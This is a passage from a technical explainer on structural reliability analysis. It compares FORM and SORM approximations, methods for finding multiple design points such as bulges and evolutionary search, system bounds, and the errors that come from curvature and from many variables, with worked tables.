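where Im takes the imaginary part. The bracket contains the characteristic function of the quadratic approximation to G, a transform of its probability distribution. It is a simple product because the y's are independent. A computer evaluates this integral in a moment for any number of variables, without running the structural model again. According to Zhao and Ono, Tvedt derived exact results for the paraboloid in 1988 and extended them to all quadratic functions of normal variables in 1990. The result is exact for the fitted surface, but a real limit-state surface is seldom a paraboloid.

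Tvedt had earlier published a three-term closed-form formula that engineers can evaluate by hand. Its first term is Breitung's formula, and the other two correct it for moderate β. For the parabola it gives 1.043 × 10⁻³, within 0.1% of the exact value.

### Surfaces that bend toward the origin

The parabola above bends away from the origin, and all of these formulas handle that case well. If we reverse its curvature, so that failure occurs when u₁ ≥ 3 − 0.1u₂², the failure domain wraps partly around the origin and P rises. The table shows the effect of sharper bending, with β = 3 throughout and all probabilities in thousandths.

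| Curvature κ | FORM | Breitung | Hohenbichler–Rackwitz | Tvedt, three terms | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| −0.2 | 1.35 | 2.13 | 2.30 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| −0.3 | 1.35 | 4.27 | 11.0 | not valid | 3.00 |
| −1/3 | 1.35 | infinite | undefined | not valid | 3.41 |

Breitung's formula diverges as βκ approaches −1. The sphere of radius β around the origin touches the surface at the design point and, in the sign convention used here, has curvature −1/β. When the surface's curvature is close to this value, the surface stays near the sphere for some distance. Points along that stretch are almost as close to the origin as the design point, so the density there is barely lower. In the derivation, the bell curve with variance 1/(1 + βκ) becomes infinitely wide. The true probability stays finite because the parabola eventually leaves the sphere, but the formula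 doesn't account for this because it uses only the curvature at the design point. If βκ is below −1, the surface passes inside the sphere and the point isn't a design point.

The refinements break down at less negative curvatures. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's version diverges when 3.28κ, rather than 3κ, reaches −1, at κ = −0.305. At κ = −0.3 it already overestimates the failure probability by a factor of 3.7. According to the OpenTURNS documentation, Tvedt's three-term formula requires both 1 + βκ > 0 and 1 + (β + 1)κ > 0, so at β = 3, κ must be above −0.25.

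Zhao and Ono reprint a test by Hohenbichler and Rackwitz that shows the same asymmetry in a problem with a known answer. The inputs are independent exponential variables with mean 1, and failure means their sum is either too large or too small. With two variables and thresholds of 11.77 and 0.0141, each kind of failure has a probability of 9.9 × 10⁻⁵.

When failure means the sum is too small, the surface in standard normal space bends away from the origin. FORM gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, 2.6 times the true probability, and the second-order result is 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, only about 4% too low. When failure means the sum is too large, the surface bends toward the origin, with βκ ≈ −0.83. FORM gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the true probability, and the second-order result is 1.29 × 10⁻⁴, 30% too high. Zhao and Ono label these second-order figures as Breitung's, but they match the refined formula. Breitung's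 formula would give about 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ for the large sum, which is closer to the true probability.

A surface that bends only slightly toward the origin causes no such trouble. At the design point of the hanger with the lognormal load, G has a gradient of length 7.11, and its only nonzero second derivative, with respect to u₂, is −0.86. The tangent line runs in the direction (0.91, 0.42), so the curvature is

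κ = 0.42² × (−0.86)/7.11 ≈ −0.021,

and βκ is −0.087. FORM gives 2.26 × 10⁻⁵, Breitung's formula gives 2.36 × 10⁻⁵, and both the refined formula and the exact integral give 2.37 × 10⁻⁵. FORM therefore underestimates the hanger's failure probability by about 5%.

### Why engineers accept errors of this size

FORM's 29% error for the parabola amounts to using a reliability index of 3.00 instead of 3.08. By comparison, the choice between a normal and a lognormal load changed the hanger's failure probability by a factor of 22. An engineer who can't tell which distribution is right has little reason to worry about the 29% error, and even less about the 2.3% error that remains after Breitung's correction.

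FORM also needs very few model runs to reach this accuracy. Starting from the origin, the HL-RF search finds the parabola's design point in one step. Evaluating G and its two slopes at both points takes six runs, and the curvature takes three more. Monte Carlo sampling would need about 96,000 runs to estimate the same probability with a 10% coefficient of variation.

These results helped make the methods standard. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) says that researchers completed the mathematical theory in the 1980s. It suggests that FORM and SORM may still be the most important results behind modern design codes, even though it proposes a rival method for problems where the gradient search fails. Mansour and Olsson call FORM the most widely used approximation of the reliability index,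 and *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) describes both methods as still central to structural and mechanical reliability analysis.

However, most of the favourable examples share a smooth surface, a single design point, few variables and mild curvature. For the two-variable sum of exponentials, which lacks only the mild curvature, FORM is wrong by more than a factor of two in both directions.

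### What the second derivatives cost

SORM needs the Hessian, the matrix of G's second derivatives, at the design point. The formulas use the part of this matrix that lies in the tangent plane, divided by the length of the gradient. The eigenvalues of the result are the curvatures κᵢ. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) gives the Hessian as the reason SORM usually takes more computation than FORM.

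An engineer who can run the model but not differentiate it estimates each second derivative by changing two inputs at once and measuring the change in G. This takes one run for every pair of inputs, including each input paired with itself, or n(n+1)/2 runs beyond those for the gradient. Ten inputs require 55 extra runs, fewer than the 77 of a seven-step FORM search. Fifty inputs require 1,275, compared with 357 for the search. At one hour per run, the search with fifty inputs would take about 15 days and the second derivatives another 53.

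Noise in the model is a bigger problem for second derivatives than for slopes, because the engineer divides by the square of the step. If the hanger's G has an error of up to 0.01 kN and the step is 0.1, the estimated second derivative could be wrong by 4, when its true value at the design point is −0.86.

Designers optimizing a structure must also repeat the reliability calculation for each candidate design. Mansour and Olsson cite a widely used car-crash problem with eleven random quantities and ten constraints. Reaching a target reliability of 90% took 26,984 model runs with the usual search for the design point, and 3,324 with a variant that fixes the distance from the origin and looks for the lowest G at that distance. Computing a Hessian every time would add to these counts, and the faster optimization methods that Mansour and Olsson reviewed all relied on FORM. But when they solved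 the crash problem, the FORM-based methods produced designs that fell far short of the reliability targets.

One way to reduce computation is to fit a curved surface to a few points instead of calculating second derivatives. Der Kiureghian, Lin and Hwang (1987), in *Second-Order Reliability Approximations*, fitted a paraboloid to points on the limit-state surface around the design point, and reported that this took less computation than the existing method and was insensitive to noise. Fortuna's *Second-Order Reliability Methods*, the documentation of an open-source package, describes a version that fits each side of the design point separately. This helps when the surface bends more sharply on one side than on the other, which a single curvature can't represent.

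Zhao and Ono's point-fitted variant needs neither the Hessian nor the gradient of the true G. It works as follows.

1. Choose a centre, usually the point that corresponds to the mean of the inputs.
2. Run the model at the centre and at two points on either side of it along each axis, which makes 2n + 1 runs.
3. Fit a quadratic function without cross terms, a₀ + Σγⱼuⱼ + Σλⱼuⱼ². It has 2n + 1 coefficients, so the runs determine it exactly.
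4. Find the design point of the fitted function, make it the new centre, and repeat until the centre stops moving.

In Zhao and Ono's experience, this takes three to six rounds. They tested it on G = 80 − x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 25, and x₂ is lognormal with mean 80 and standard deviation 64. The first round gave a design-point distance of 2.95, compared with the correct 2.55. After four rounds, or about 20 runs, the distance was right to three decimal places and the failure probability was 4.013 × 10⁻³, compared with an exact 4.020 × 10⁻³. FORM would give about 5.4 × 10⁻³.

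Zhao and Ono also added noise, as small, rapid sine waves, to a linear function of six lognormal variables. Each wave had a height of only 0.001 but a slope of up to 1, as steep as the function itself in two of its variables. Such noise could ruin a gradient estimated with a very small step. The fitted surface uses points much farther apart, and its reliability index changed only from 2.2732 to 2.2734. But the surface has no cross terms, so it can miss curvature that comes from two variables acting together.

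To turn the fitted surface into a probability, Zhao and Ono replace all the principal curvatures by their average, 1/R. The sum of the squared sideways variables has a chi-square distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom, so the failure probability becomes a single integral,

P ≈ ∫₀^∞ Φ(−β − t/(2R)) f(t) dt,

where f is the chi-square density. They also give an empirical formula for the result, which they found by regression and trial and error. The average curvature follows directly from the diagonal of the Hessian and the direction of the design point, so the engineer doesn't have to rotate any axes or find any eigenvalues. Zhao and Ono thought that these steps were one reason practising engineers had made little use of SORM.

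Averaging the curvatures fails when the surface bends toward the origin in some directions and away from it in others. With β = 3 and curvatures of 0.2 and −0.2, the average is zero, so the method gives the same answer as FORM, but Breitung's product is 1/√(1.6 × 0.4) = 1.25, which raises FORM's estimate by 25%. Zhao and Ono tested their formula and four older ones on surfaces with curvatures of both signs and found significant errors in all five.

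Computing the Hessian takes much less computation when software can differentiate the model automatically. Schorlepp and Grafke apply SORM to systems that random noise drives over time, such as a substance carried by a turbulent flow. Every time step adds new random inputs, so the full Hessian quickly becomes too large to compute. But they can find its product with any chosen vector by solving a few differential equations about as large as the original model. Repeating this finds the directions with the strongest curvature. The remaining directions have curvatures near zero, so they contribute factors close to 1 and can be left out.

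With noise of constant strength, the number of solves doesn't grow as the time steps get finer. If the strength of the noise depends on the state of the system, the number does grow for Breitung's product, so Schorlepp and Grafke replace the product with a modified determinant that avoids this growth. They warn that SORM can still be inaccurate for a complicated failure region, and in such cases they recommend it as a first step before sampling.

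## Errors from several failure points

SORM corrects for the shape of the limit-state surface near one design point. It does not account for failures that cluster around a different point, and many structures have more than one such cluster. For example, a frame can collapse by leaning sideways or by its beam sagging, and each kind of collapse has its own most likely combination of loads and strengths.

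Trần and Staat (2014), in *Uncertain Multimode Failure and Limit Analysis of Shells*, distinguish two errors that can arise when there are several design points. The search may find the nearest design point while others also contribute substantially to P. Or it may stop at a point that is nearest only within its own neighbourhood, so FORM misses the region where most failures occur. Both errors make the structure look safer than it is, but the second can be thousands of times larger.

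### A factor of two or a factor of thousands

If the surface has k well-separated design points, all at distance β, each tangent plane cuts off a probability of Φ(−β). P is then about kΦ(−β), and a FORM estimate from one point is too small by about a factor of k. One test problem in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* has seven failure regions at the same distance, so a single plane would account for about a seventh of P.

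Curvature can change this factor. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) studies the function

G = β²/2 − |u₁u₂|,

whose surface has four branches, one in each quadrant, with a design point on each. Every branch bends away from the origin with βκ = 1, so Breitung's formula divides each plane's contribution by √2. The total is 4/√2 = 2.83 times Φ(−β). FORM with one point is therefore too low by a factor of 2.83, and FORM with all four is 41% too high.

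The error is much larger when the search stops at the wrong point, because the normal tail falls steeply. In the table, the nearest design point is at distance 3, where the plane cuts off a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻³, but the search returns a point farther away.

| Distance of the point found | FORM's estimate | Too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 43 |
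| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,700 |

Because of the same steepness, missing a distant design point does little harm once the nearest one is known. If the nearest is at distance 3, leaving out another at 4 lowers the estimate by about 2%, and leaving out one at 5 lowers it by 0.02%. An engineer therefore needs to find the nearest point and any others that are at most about half a unit farther from the origin.

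The component that fails when u₁ reaches 3.5 or u₂ reaches 3, for which HL-RF returned β = 3.5, suffers from both errors. FORM gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The two events are independent, so the exact failure probability is

1 − (1 − Φ(−3))(1 − Φ(−3.5)) = 1.58 × 10⁻³,

which is 6.8 times larger. Most of the gap comes from having the wrong point. If the search had found the point at distance 3 and missed the other, the estimate would have been only 15% too low.

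### Pushing the search away from points it has found

Restarting the search from random places may lead back to the same design point every time. *Multiple design points in first and second-order reliability* (Der Kiureghian and Dakessian, 1998) proposed a systematic method that changes the surface so that the search can't return to a point it has already found.

1. Find a design point u₁* in the usual way.
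2. Add a "bulge" to G around that point. Within a distance r of u₁*, the bulge is B₁(u) = s(r² − ‖u − u₁*‖²)², and beyond that distance it is zero. It makes the inputs near u₁* look safer than they are, which pushes the limit-state surface outward there.
3. Search again with G + B₁ in place of G. This leads to another design point, u₂*.
4. Add a second bulge around u₂*, keep the first, and continue.

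Squaring the bracket makes both the bulge and its slope fall to zero at the edge, so the new surface has no corner that could disrupt a gradient search. The radius r is γ times the design point's distance from the origin. A second parameter, δ, sets the height s so that the bulge would push a flat surface outward by δβ.

Eventually no genuine design points remain, and the search settles at the foot of a bulge, where the deformed surface comes closest to the origin. Trần and Staat stop the search when it reaches such a spurious point. They report from experience, without a proof, that this happens only when no genuine design point is left to find.

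Der Kiureghian and Dakessian's test problem has two independent standard normal variables and the limit-state function

G = 5 − u₂ − ½(u₁ − 0.1)².

The surface is a parabola that wraps around the origin on both sides. Its design points are (−2.74, 0.96), at distance 2.906, and (2.92, 1.04), at distance 3.094. *FERUM 4.1 User's Guide* (Bourinet, 2010) recommends γ = 1.1 and δ = 0.75. With these settings, the first bulge has a radius of 3.20 and raises G at the first design point from 0 to about 23. The second design point is 5.66 from the first, outside the bulge, so the next search can find it.

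| Method | Estimate of P |
|---|---|
| FORM, nearer point only | 1.83 × 10⁻³ |
| FORM, farther point only | 0.99 × 10⁻³ |
| FORM, both points | 2.82 × 10⁻³ |
| Reference value | 3.02 × 10⁻³ |

FORM underestimates the failure probability by 39% if the search finds only the nearer point, and by 67% if it finds only the farther one. Using both points reduces the error to 7%. Most of this remaining error comes from curvature, since applying Breitung's formula at each point raises the total to 2.99 × 10⁻³. The problem has become a standard demonstration for software, and OpenTURNS's *Use the FORM algorithm in case of several design points* reproduces all three FORM figures.

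Der Kiureghian and Dakessian also applied the method to a structure with a tuned mass damper. The damper is a weight mounted on springs, usually near the top of a building, whose natural frequency matches the building's. When the building sways, the weight moves out of step with it and absorbs energy. If the building turns out stiffer or more flexible than the designer assumed, the frequencies no longer match and the damper works poorly. Failures can therefore occur at both ends of the range of stiffness, with safe buildings in between.

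A simplified version shows how both errors can arise from one damper. Suppose the building's stiffness is the only random input, and the building fails when its stiffness is more than 3 standard deviations above or below the mean. Then P is 2Φ(−3) = 2.7 × 10⁻³, and FORM gives exactly half of that. If the designer has tuned the damper slightly too low, the limits might be 3 standard deviations above the mean and 4 below. Then P is 1.38 × 10⁻³, and a search that happens to go downward gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

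Au, Papadimitriou and Beck (1999), in *Reliability of Uncertain Dynamical Systems with Multiple Design Points*, also studied structures with tuned mass dampers and found that several design points contributed significantly to the failure probability. They approximated the probability from the geometry at these points, then used the same information for importance sampling, which draws more samples where failures are likely and reweights them. This converged substantially faster than sampling based on one design point. *Treatment of Multiple Design Points in Reliability Methods* (1998) applies the same approach to a ten-storey building with a damper, where more than one design point also matters.

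### Adding the planes together

Adding the failure probabilities from several tangent planes counts some failures twice, because a very high load can put a structure beyond two planes at once. Engineers handle this by treating the design points as a series system, which fails when any of its parts fails.

For a design point at distance βᵢ with sensitivity factors αᵢ, the region beyond the tangent plane is αᵢ·u ≥ βᵢ. Such a region is a half-space, and the approximate failure domain is the union of all of them. As Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, explain, the variables Yᵢ = αᵢ·u are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between any two is

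ρᵢⱼ = αᵢ·αⱼ,

the cosine of the angle between the directions of the two design points. The system's failure probability is therefore

P ≈ 1 − Φₘ(β₁, …, βₘ; R),

where Φₘ is the joint cumulative distribution function of m normal variables with correlation matrix R. This requires no further runs of the structural model.

With two design points, the formula reduces to P₁ + P₂ − P₁₂, where P₁₂ is the probability of being beyond both planes:

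P₁₂ = Φ(−β₁)Φ(−β₂) + ∫₀^ρ φ₂(β₁, β₂; z) dz.

Here φ₂(β₁, β₂; z) is the joint density of two standard normal variables with correlation z. The first term is the result for independent modes, and the integral adds the effect of correlation. The table gives probabilities, in thousandths, for two failure modes that both have β = 3, so that each has a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻³.

| Correlation | Angle between directions | Beyond both planes | Beyond at least one | Error factor with one point |
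|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 180° | 0 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.002 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.08 | 2.62 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.61 | 2.09 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0° | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

Even a correlation of 0.5 barely changes the total, because a sample that just reaches one plane is usually well short of the other. Overlap matters when the two directions are close together. For the damper in the simplified example, the correlation is −1, since no building can be both too stiff and too flexible, so the probabilities add.

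With more modes, the joint distribution function is harder to compute, and Papaioannou and Straub give this as the reason why engineers often use bounds. The crudest bounds need only the individual probabilities. P can't be smaller than the largest of them or larger than their sum. Ditlevsen's bounds of 1979 also use the probabilities of each pair of modes:

P₁ + Σᵢ max(0, Pᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ) ≤ P ≤ Σᵢ Pᵢ − Σᵢ maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ,

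where j runs over the modes before i, and the sums that contain Pᵢⱼ start at i = 2. Each new mode adds its own probability minus its overlap with earlier modes. The lower bound subtracts every pairwise overlap, which may remove the same failures more than once. The upper bound subtracts only the largest. The result depends on the order of the modes, and Trần and Staat recommend starting with the most probable.

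They used these bounds on a frame of three plates under a horizontal and a vertical load, modelled with 300 finite elements. The random inputs were the two loads and the yield stress. Such a frame collapses when it yields along enough lines and begins to turn about them like hinges. It can collapse by swaying sideways, by its beam sagging, or by both at once, which they call the frame mode. The bulge method found a design point for each of these three modes.

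| Mode | β | Probability (thousandths) | Overlap with sway | Overlap with frame mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sway | 3.083 | 1.023 | – | – |
| Frame | 3.240 | 0.598 | 0.301 | – |
| Beam | 3.461 | 0.269 | 0.037 | 0.155 |

In thousandths, the lower bound is 1.023 + (0.598 − 0.301) + (0.269 − 0.037 − 0.155) = 1.40, and the upper bound is 1.890 − 0.301 − 0.155 = 1.43. The crude bounds would be 1.02 and 1.89. FORM with the sway point alone would omit more than a quarter of the total failure probability, and a search that stopped at the beam point would give only about a fifth of it.

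Ditlevsen's bounds differ here by less than 3%, but they bracket the probability of the union of half-spaces, not the failure probability of the frame, as Trần and Staat point out. Their SORM result for the frame mode is 1.10 × 10⁻³, nearly twice the FORM result of 0.598 × 10⁻³ that went into the bounds. Narrow bounds are therefore weak evidence that the planes fit the surface well, and they omit any mode the search hasn't found.

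### An evolutionary search

The bulge method relies on a gradient search and shares its difficulties. *Structural Reliability Analysis of Limit State Functions With Multiple Design Points* (Barranco-Cicilia, Castro-Prates de Lima and Sudati-Sagrilo, 2009) replaces the method's early stages with random mutations. The algorithm starts at the origin and adds a random normal step to every coordinate. It keeps the new point only if it fails and has a higher probability density than the last failing point. These steps need only the sign of G, not its slope.

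After a set number of steps, the algorithm records the best point, draws a sphere around it, and repeats the search outside the sphere. It stops when the latest point is well on the safe side of the surface, with G above about 0.5. HL-RF then starts from each recorded point and finds the exact position.

On Der Kiureghian and Dakessian's parabola, 1,000 random steps gave reliability indices within 0.25% of the correct values, and 10,000 gave them within 0.1%. Even 100 steps were enough for HL-RF to then converge to the two design points. The resulting FORM estimate was again 2.82 × 10⁻³, and importance sampling around the two points gave 3.04 × 10⁻³.

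Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues then analysed a textbook frame with seven random variables, the plane version of Trần and Staat's example. It has the same three modes, here with β = 2.71, 2.88 and 3.44. The method found all three with at most 100 random steps per search. FORM gave a system failure probability of 4.64 × 10⁻³, and plain Monte Carlo sampling gave 4.78 × 10⁻³, a difference of 3%. The sway mode alone would have given 3.36 × 10⁻³.

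Without HL-RF, locating the frame's design points precisely would have taken an estimated 10⁷ to 10⁸ random steps. The failure probabilities in both examples are also high, at 0.3% and 0.5%. The algorithm has nothing to improve on until a random step lands in the failure domain, which is less likely when failures are rarer or there are more variables. These examples therefore don't show that 100 steps would be enough for a structure with a failure probability of one in a million.

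The radius of the sphere also affects the estimate. Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues suggest a radius between 1 and 3. They used 3 for the parabola and 1 for the frame. In the frame, the design points for swaying and for the combined mode are only 1.58 apart. A sphere of radius 3 around the first would have hidden the second, and the estimate from the remaining two modes would have been about a fifth too low.

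The bulge method has the same weakness, because an engineer has to choose the bulge's radius before knowing how far apart the design points are. In Trần and Staat's frame, the other two design points are 1.54 and 2.98 from the sway point. The recommended γ of 1.1 would have produced a bulge of radius 3.39, covering both, but they chose γ = 0.4, for a radius of 1.23. A smaller bulge leaves more room for spurious points, and after finding the three genuine design points, their search returned two spurious ones, at distances 3.31 and 4.07. They recognized both as spurious because each lay within the radius of an earlier bulge.

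### No guarantee that the nearest point has been found

None of these searches can show that no nearer design point remains. According to *MultiFORM*, the OpenTURNS documentation for a program that uses the bulge method, the search can fail or return an incomplete list of points. Papaioannou and Straub say their formulas apply to a surface with several design points only if the engineer can identify all the relevant ones. Der Kiureghian (2024), in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*, says more generally that no measure of FORM's inherent error is available.

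Random restarts give some evidence that the search has found the nearest design point, but how much depends on the fraction of starting points that lead there, which the engineer doesn't know. If that fraction is 5%, twenty restarts will all miss the point with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 59 restarts. If only one starting point in a thousand leads there, it takes about 3,000, and it would be no surprise if twenty restarts all agreed and still missed the nearest point.

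To rule out a nearer failure point, the engineer would have to show that G is positive everywhere within distance β of the origin. Checking a grid with a spacing of 0.5 inside a ball of radius 3 takes about 113 model runs with two variables and about 150 million with ten. A narrow failure region could still lie between grid points, unless the engineer knew a limit on how steeply G can fall. Gerasimov and Vořechovský point out that the usual search assumes G decreases toward the most central failure point, which may not hold for complicated functions. Sampling can also miss failure points. Subset simulation found all four points of the four-branch function in only 9 of 50 runs.

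An incomplete list of design points can be hard to recognize from the result. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) compares methods on a plate with eight holes, whose random field is described by 20 normal variables. The bulge method, which searches for several design points and uses FORM, gave a failure probability of 0.65 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,168 model runs. Importance sampling gave 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ with a coefficient of variation of 10%, so the FORM estimate was too low by about a factor of two. A missed design point or curvature at the points found could explain the error, but an engineer couldn't tell which from the FORM probability and run count alone.

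Engineers can reply that they seldom search blindly, because they often know from structural mechanics how a structure can fail before they calculate any probabilities. Trần and Staat expected their frame to have three collapse modes, and stopped searching once they had found three design points and two spurious ones. The textbook analysis of the plane frame needed no special search, because it used a separate limit-state function for each mode, with FORM applied to each. For the component with limits at 3 and 3.5, this approach would find both design points immediately, since each function on its own is a plane.

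This is a strong reply for simple frames and for systems whose components engineers already assess one by one. It also helps with the damper, because anyone who understands how a damper works would start one search from a stiff building and another from a flexible one. But a single failure mode can have more than one design point, so listing the modes doesn't necessarily identify every design point. In the damper example, excessive swaying is one mode with one limit-state function and two design points.

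Mechanics is less helpful when a material's strength varies from place to place. A soil slope may slide through a weak zone near its foot or one higher up, and each position could produce its own design point. The engineer knows the slope can slide, but not how many separate patterns of weak soil would cause a slide or which pattern is most probable.

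## Errors from strong curvature and from many variables

FORM estimates the failure probability as Φ(−β), where β is the distance from the origin to the design point. The formula leaves out the shape of the limit-state surface and the number of variables, although either can change the failure probability by a factor of thousands.

### Failure in every direction

Suppose a component fails when a random vibration carries too much energy. The vibration has n parts whose amplitudes are independent standard normal variables, and its energy is proportional to the sum of their squares. If the component fails when

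u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ² ≥ 16,

then the failure domain is everything outside a sphere of radius 4. The surface is 4 away from the origin in every direction, so FORM gives Φ(−4) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for any n. The exact answer comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard normal variables. With two variables it is simply exp(−8).

| Variables | FORM | Exact | FORM too small by a factor of |
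|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 36 |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0996 | 3,100 |
| 20 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.717 | 23,000 |

With one variable, the sphere is just the two points −4 and 4, and the error is the factor of two from missing a design point. With two or more variables, every point on the surface is a design point, and adding up tangent planes no longer helps much. For two variables, four planes, one at each end of the two axes, give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, 38% of the exact value. For ten variables, twenty such planes give 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, less than 1% of the exact value.

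SORM can't repair this either. The surface has curvature −1/4 in every tangent direction, so βκ = −1 and Breitung's formula gives infinity. An engineer who runs the search from several starting points should easily notice the problem, because the searches all return β = 4 but stop in different places.

### The circle in offshore design

Designers of ships and offshore structures use the two-variable case early in a project, when they know the wave climate but not the exact shape of the failure region. They want a set of sea states that any acceptable design must survive. Dahl and Huseby (2019), in *Buffered environmental contours*, describe the traditional way to find these sea states. The designer maps the environmental variables, such as wave height and wave period, to standard normal space with the Rosenblatt transformation, draws a circle of radius β around the origin, and maps the circle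 back to physical units to get a curve called an environmental contour.

If a failure region is convex and doesn't overlap the contour's circle, a straight line separates the two. The whole region lies beyond that line, so its probability is at most Φ(−β). The same bound holds for a sphere in any number of dimensions, so FORM never underestimates the probability of a failure region that is convex in standard normal space.

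The guarantee doesn't cover non-convex failure regions. A ship might fail in extremely high waves and also in somewhat lower waves whose period matches its natural rolling period. Each of these regions could be convex, but their union isn't, and their combined probability could be twice the target. In the worst case, the ship fails in every sea state outside the contour, which for β = 4 raises the failure probability from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

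These probabilities are easier to understand as return periods, which Dahl and Huseby define as one over the failure probability per time interval. They assume that sea states in different intervals are independent, an assumption they call fairly strict. If each interval lasts three hours, a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ means one failure in about eleven years, while a sea state outside the circle occurs about once a year. Adding wind speed as a third variable would increase the ratio between these two frequencies from 11 to 36.

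Convexity is also hard to judge in standard normal space, because the Rosenblatt transformation bends straight boundaries. Dahl and Huseby prefer contours built directly in physical units. For each direction in the plane of wave height and period, the designer samples the wave climate and finds the line that a sea state exceeds with the target probability. The contour bounds the region inside all these lines. The guarantee still requires a convex failure region, but an engineer can check convexity in metres and seconds.

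### Ninety-nine mild curvatures

The sphere has infinitely many design points and the sharpest inward curvature that a design point allows. Large errors can also occur with a single design point and gentle curvature, if there are enough variables. Let failure occur when

u₁ ≥ 3 + 0.025(u₂² + u₃² + … + u₁₀₀²).

The design point is (3, 0, …, 0), so β = 3. Each of the 99 sideways directions has curvature κ = 0.05, a quarter of the curvature of the two-variable parabola for which FORM's estimate was 29% too high and Breitung's formula was 2.3% too high. The table shows the effect of adding variables while β and κ stay the same.

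| Variables | FORM | Breitung | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.26 × 10⁻³ | 1.25 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

With a hundred variables, FORM overestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 14,000 and Breitung's formula by a factor of about 14. Both methods overestimate it because the failure domain is convex. An engineer who relied on FORM would therefore use more material than necessary, but the error wouldn't make the structure unsafe.

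If the surface bends the other way, so that failure occurs when u₁ ≥ 3 − 0.025(u₂² + … + u₁₀₀²), the exact failure probability is about 0.31. FORM still gives 0.00135. Breitung's formula multiplies this by 0.85 to the power −49.5, or about 3,100, and gives 4.2, which can't be a probability. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's refinement is even further off, giving 9.7.

The search would not reveal the problem. The point (3, 0, …, 0) is still the only design point on the whole surface, and βκ is −0.15, far from −1, where Breitung's formula diverges. FORM also gives both surfaces the same β and sensitivity factors as the plane u₁ = 3, where it is exact. Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015) say in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with many variables but can't reveal how accurate it is.

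In the dangerous case, a little sampling would expose the error. Ten random runs of the model would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one failure, while a single step of a FORM search without analytical slopes takes 101 runs. Breitung's formula gives 4.2, which is obviously wrong because a probability can't exceed 1, but only someone who has computed the curvatures would see that result. With only 50 curved directions, the formula would have returned a believable 0.08.

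### Where the random samples are

The density of a standard normal sample is highest at the origin, yet with many variables almost no samples fall near it. The probability of landing at a distance r is the density there multiplied by the area of the sphere of radius r, so it is proportional to

rⁿ⁻¹ exp(−r²/2).

The first factor grows with r and the second shrinks, and their product peaks at r = √(n−1). For large n, a sample's distance from the origin has a mean close to √n and a standard deviation of about 0.7. With a hundred variables, 99% of samples lie between 8.2 and 11.8 from the origin, and the chance that a sample lies within 3 of the origin is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴.

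"Most probable failure point" is therefore a misleading name when there are many variables. The density at a distance of 3 is about 6 × 10¹⁹ times the density at a distance of 10, but so little space lies near the design point that practically no failures occur there. A random sample also points almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, because its coordinate along that direction is usually about 1 while its length is about 10.

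FORM is still exact in such a space when the surface is a plane. A typical failing sample lies about 10 from the design point, but FORM's tangent plane still matches the surface there. If the surface curves, it may be far from the tangent plane at that distance.

For the paraboloid, the gap between the surface and the tangent plane is 0.025 times the sum of 99 squared coordinates. That sum averages 99, so the average gap is 2.475. A sample with typical sideways coordinates therefore fails only when u₁ exceeds about 5.5, rather than 3. If the surface bends toward the origin, the same sample fails when u₁ exceeds about 0.5, which happens in 30% of cases. The gap varies little, with a standard deviation of only 0.35, because variations in the 99 squared coordinates largely average out.

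The error comes from adding up 99 small gaps between the surface and the plane, so no single coordinate has to be extreme. Each sideways coordinate is usually about 1, where the surface is only 0.025 from the plane. An engineer who plotted the surface along any one axis would see an almost straight line.

Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, use this geometry to question the importance of the design point. They call the shell that contains nearly all the samples the Important Ring. The failure probability depends on how much of the ring lies in the failure domain, but the design point usually lies deep in the empty space that the ring encloses. The design point still determines exactly where the surface cuts the ring if the surface is a plane, but if the surface is strongly nonlinear, its shape near the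 design point may be a poor guide to where it cuts the ring. They direct their criticism at strongly nonlinear problems. Au and Beck had examined the limits of importance sampling in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, and Katafygiotis and Zuev use the same geometry to explain why the method generally fails when there are many variables.

### Why the curvature correction fails too

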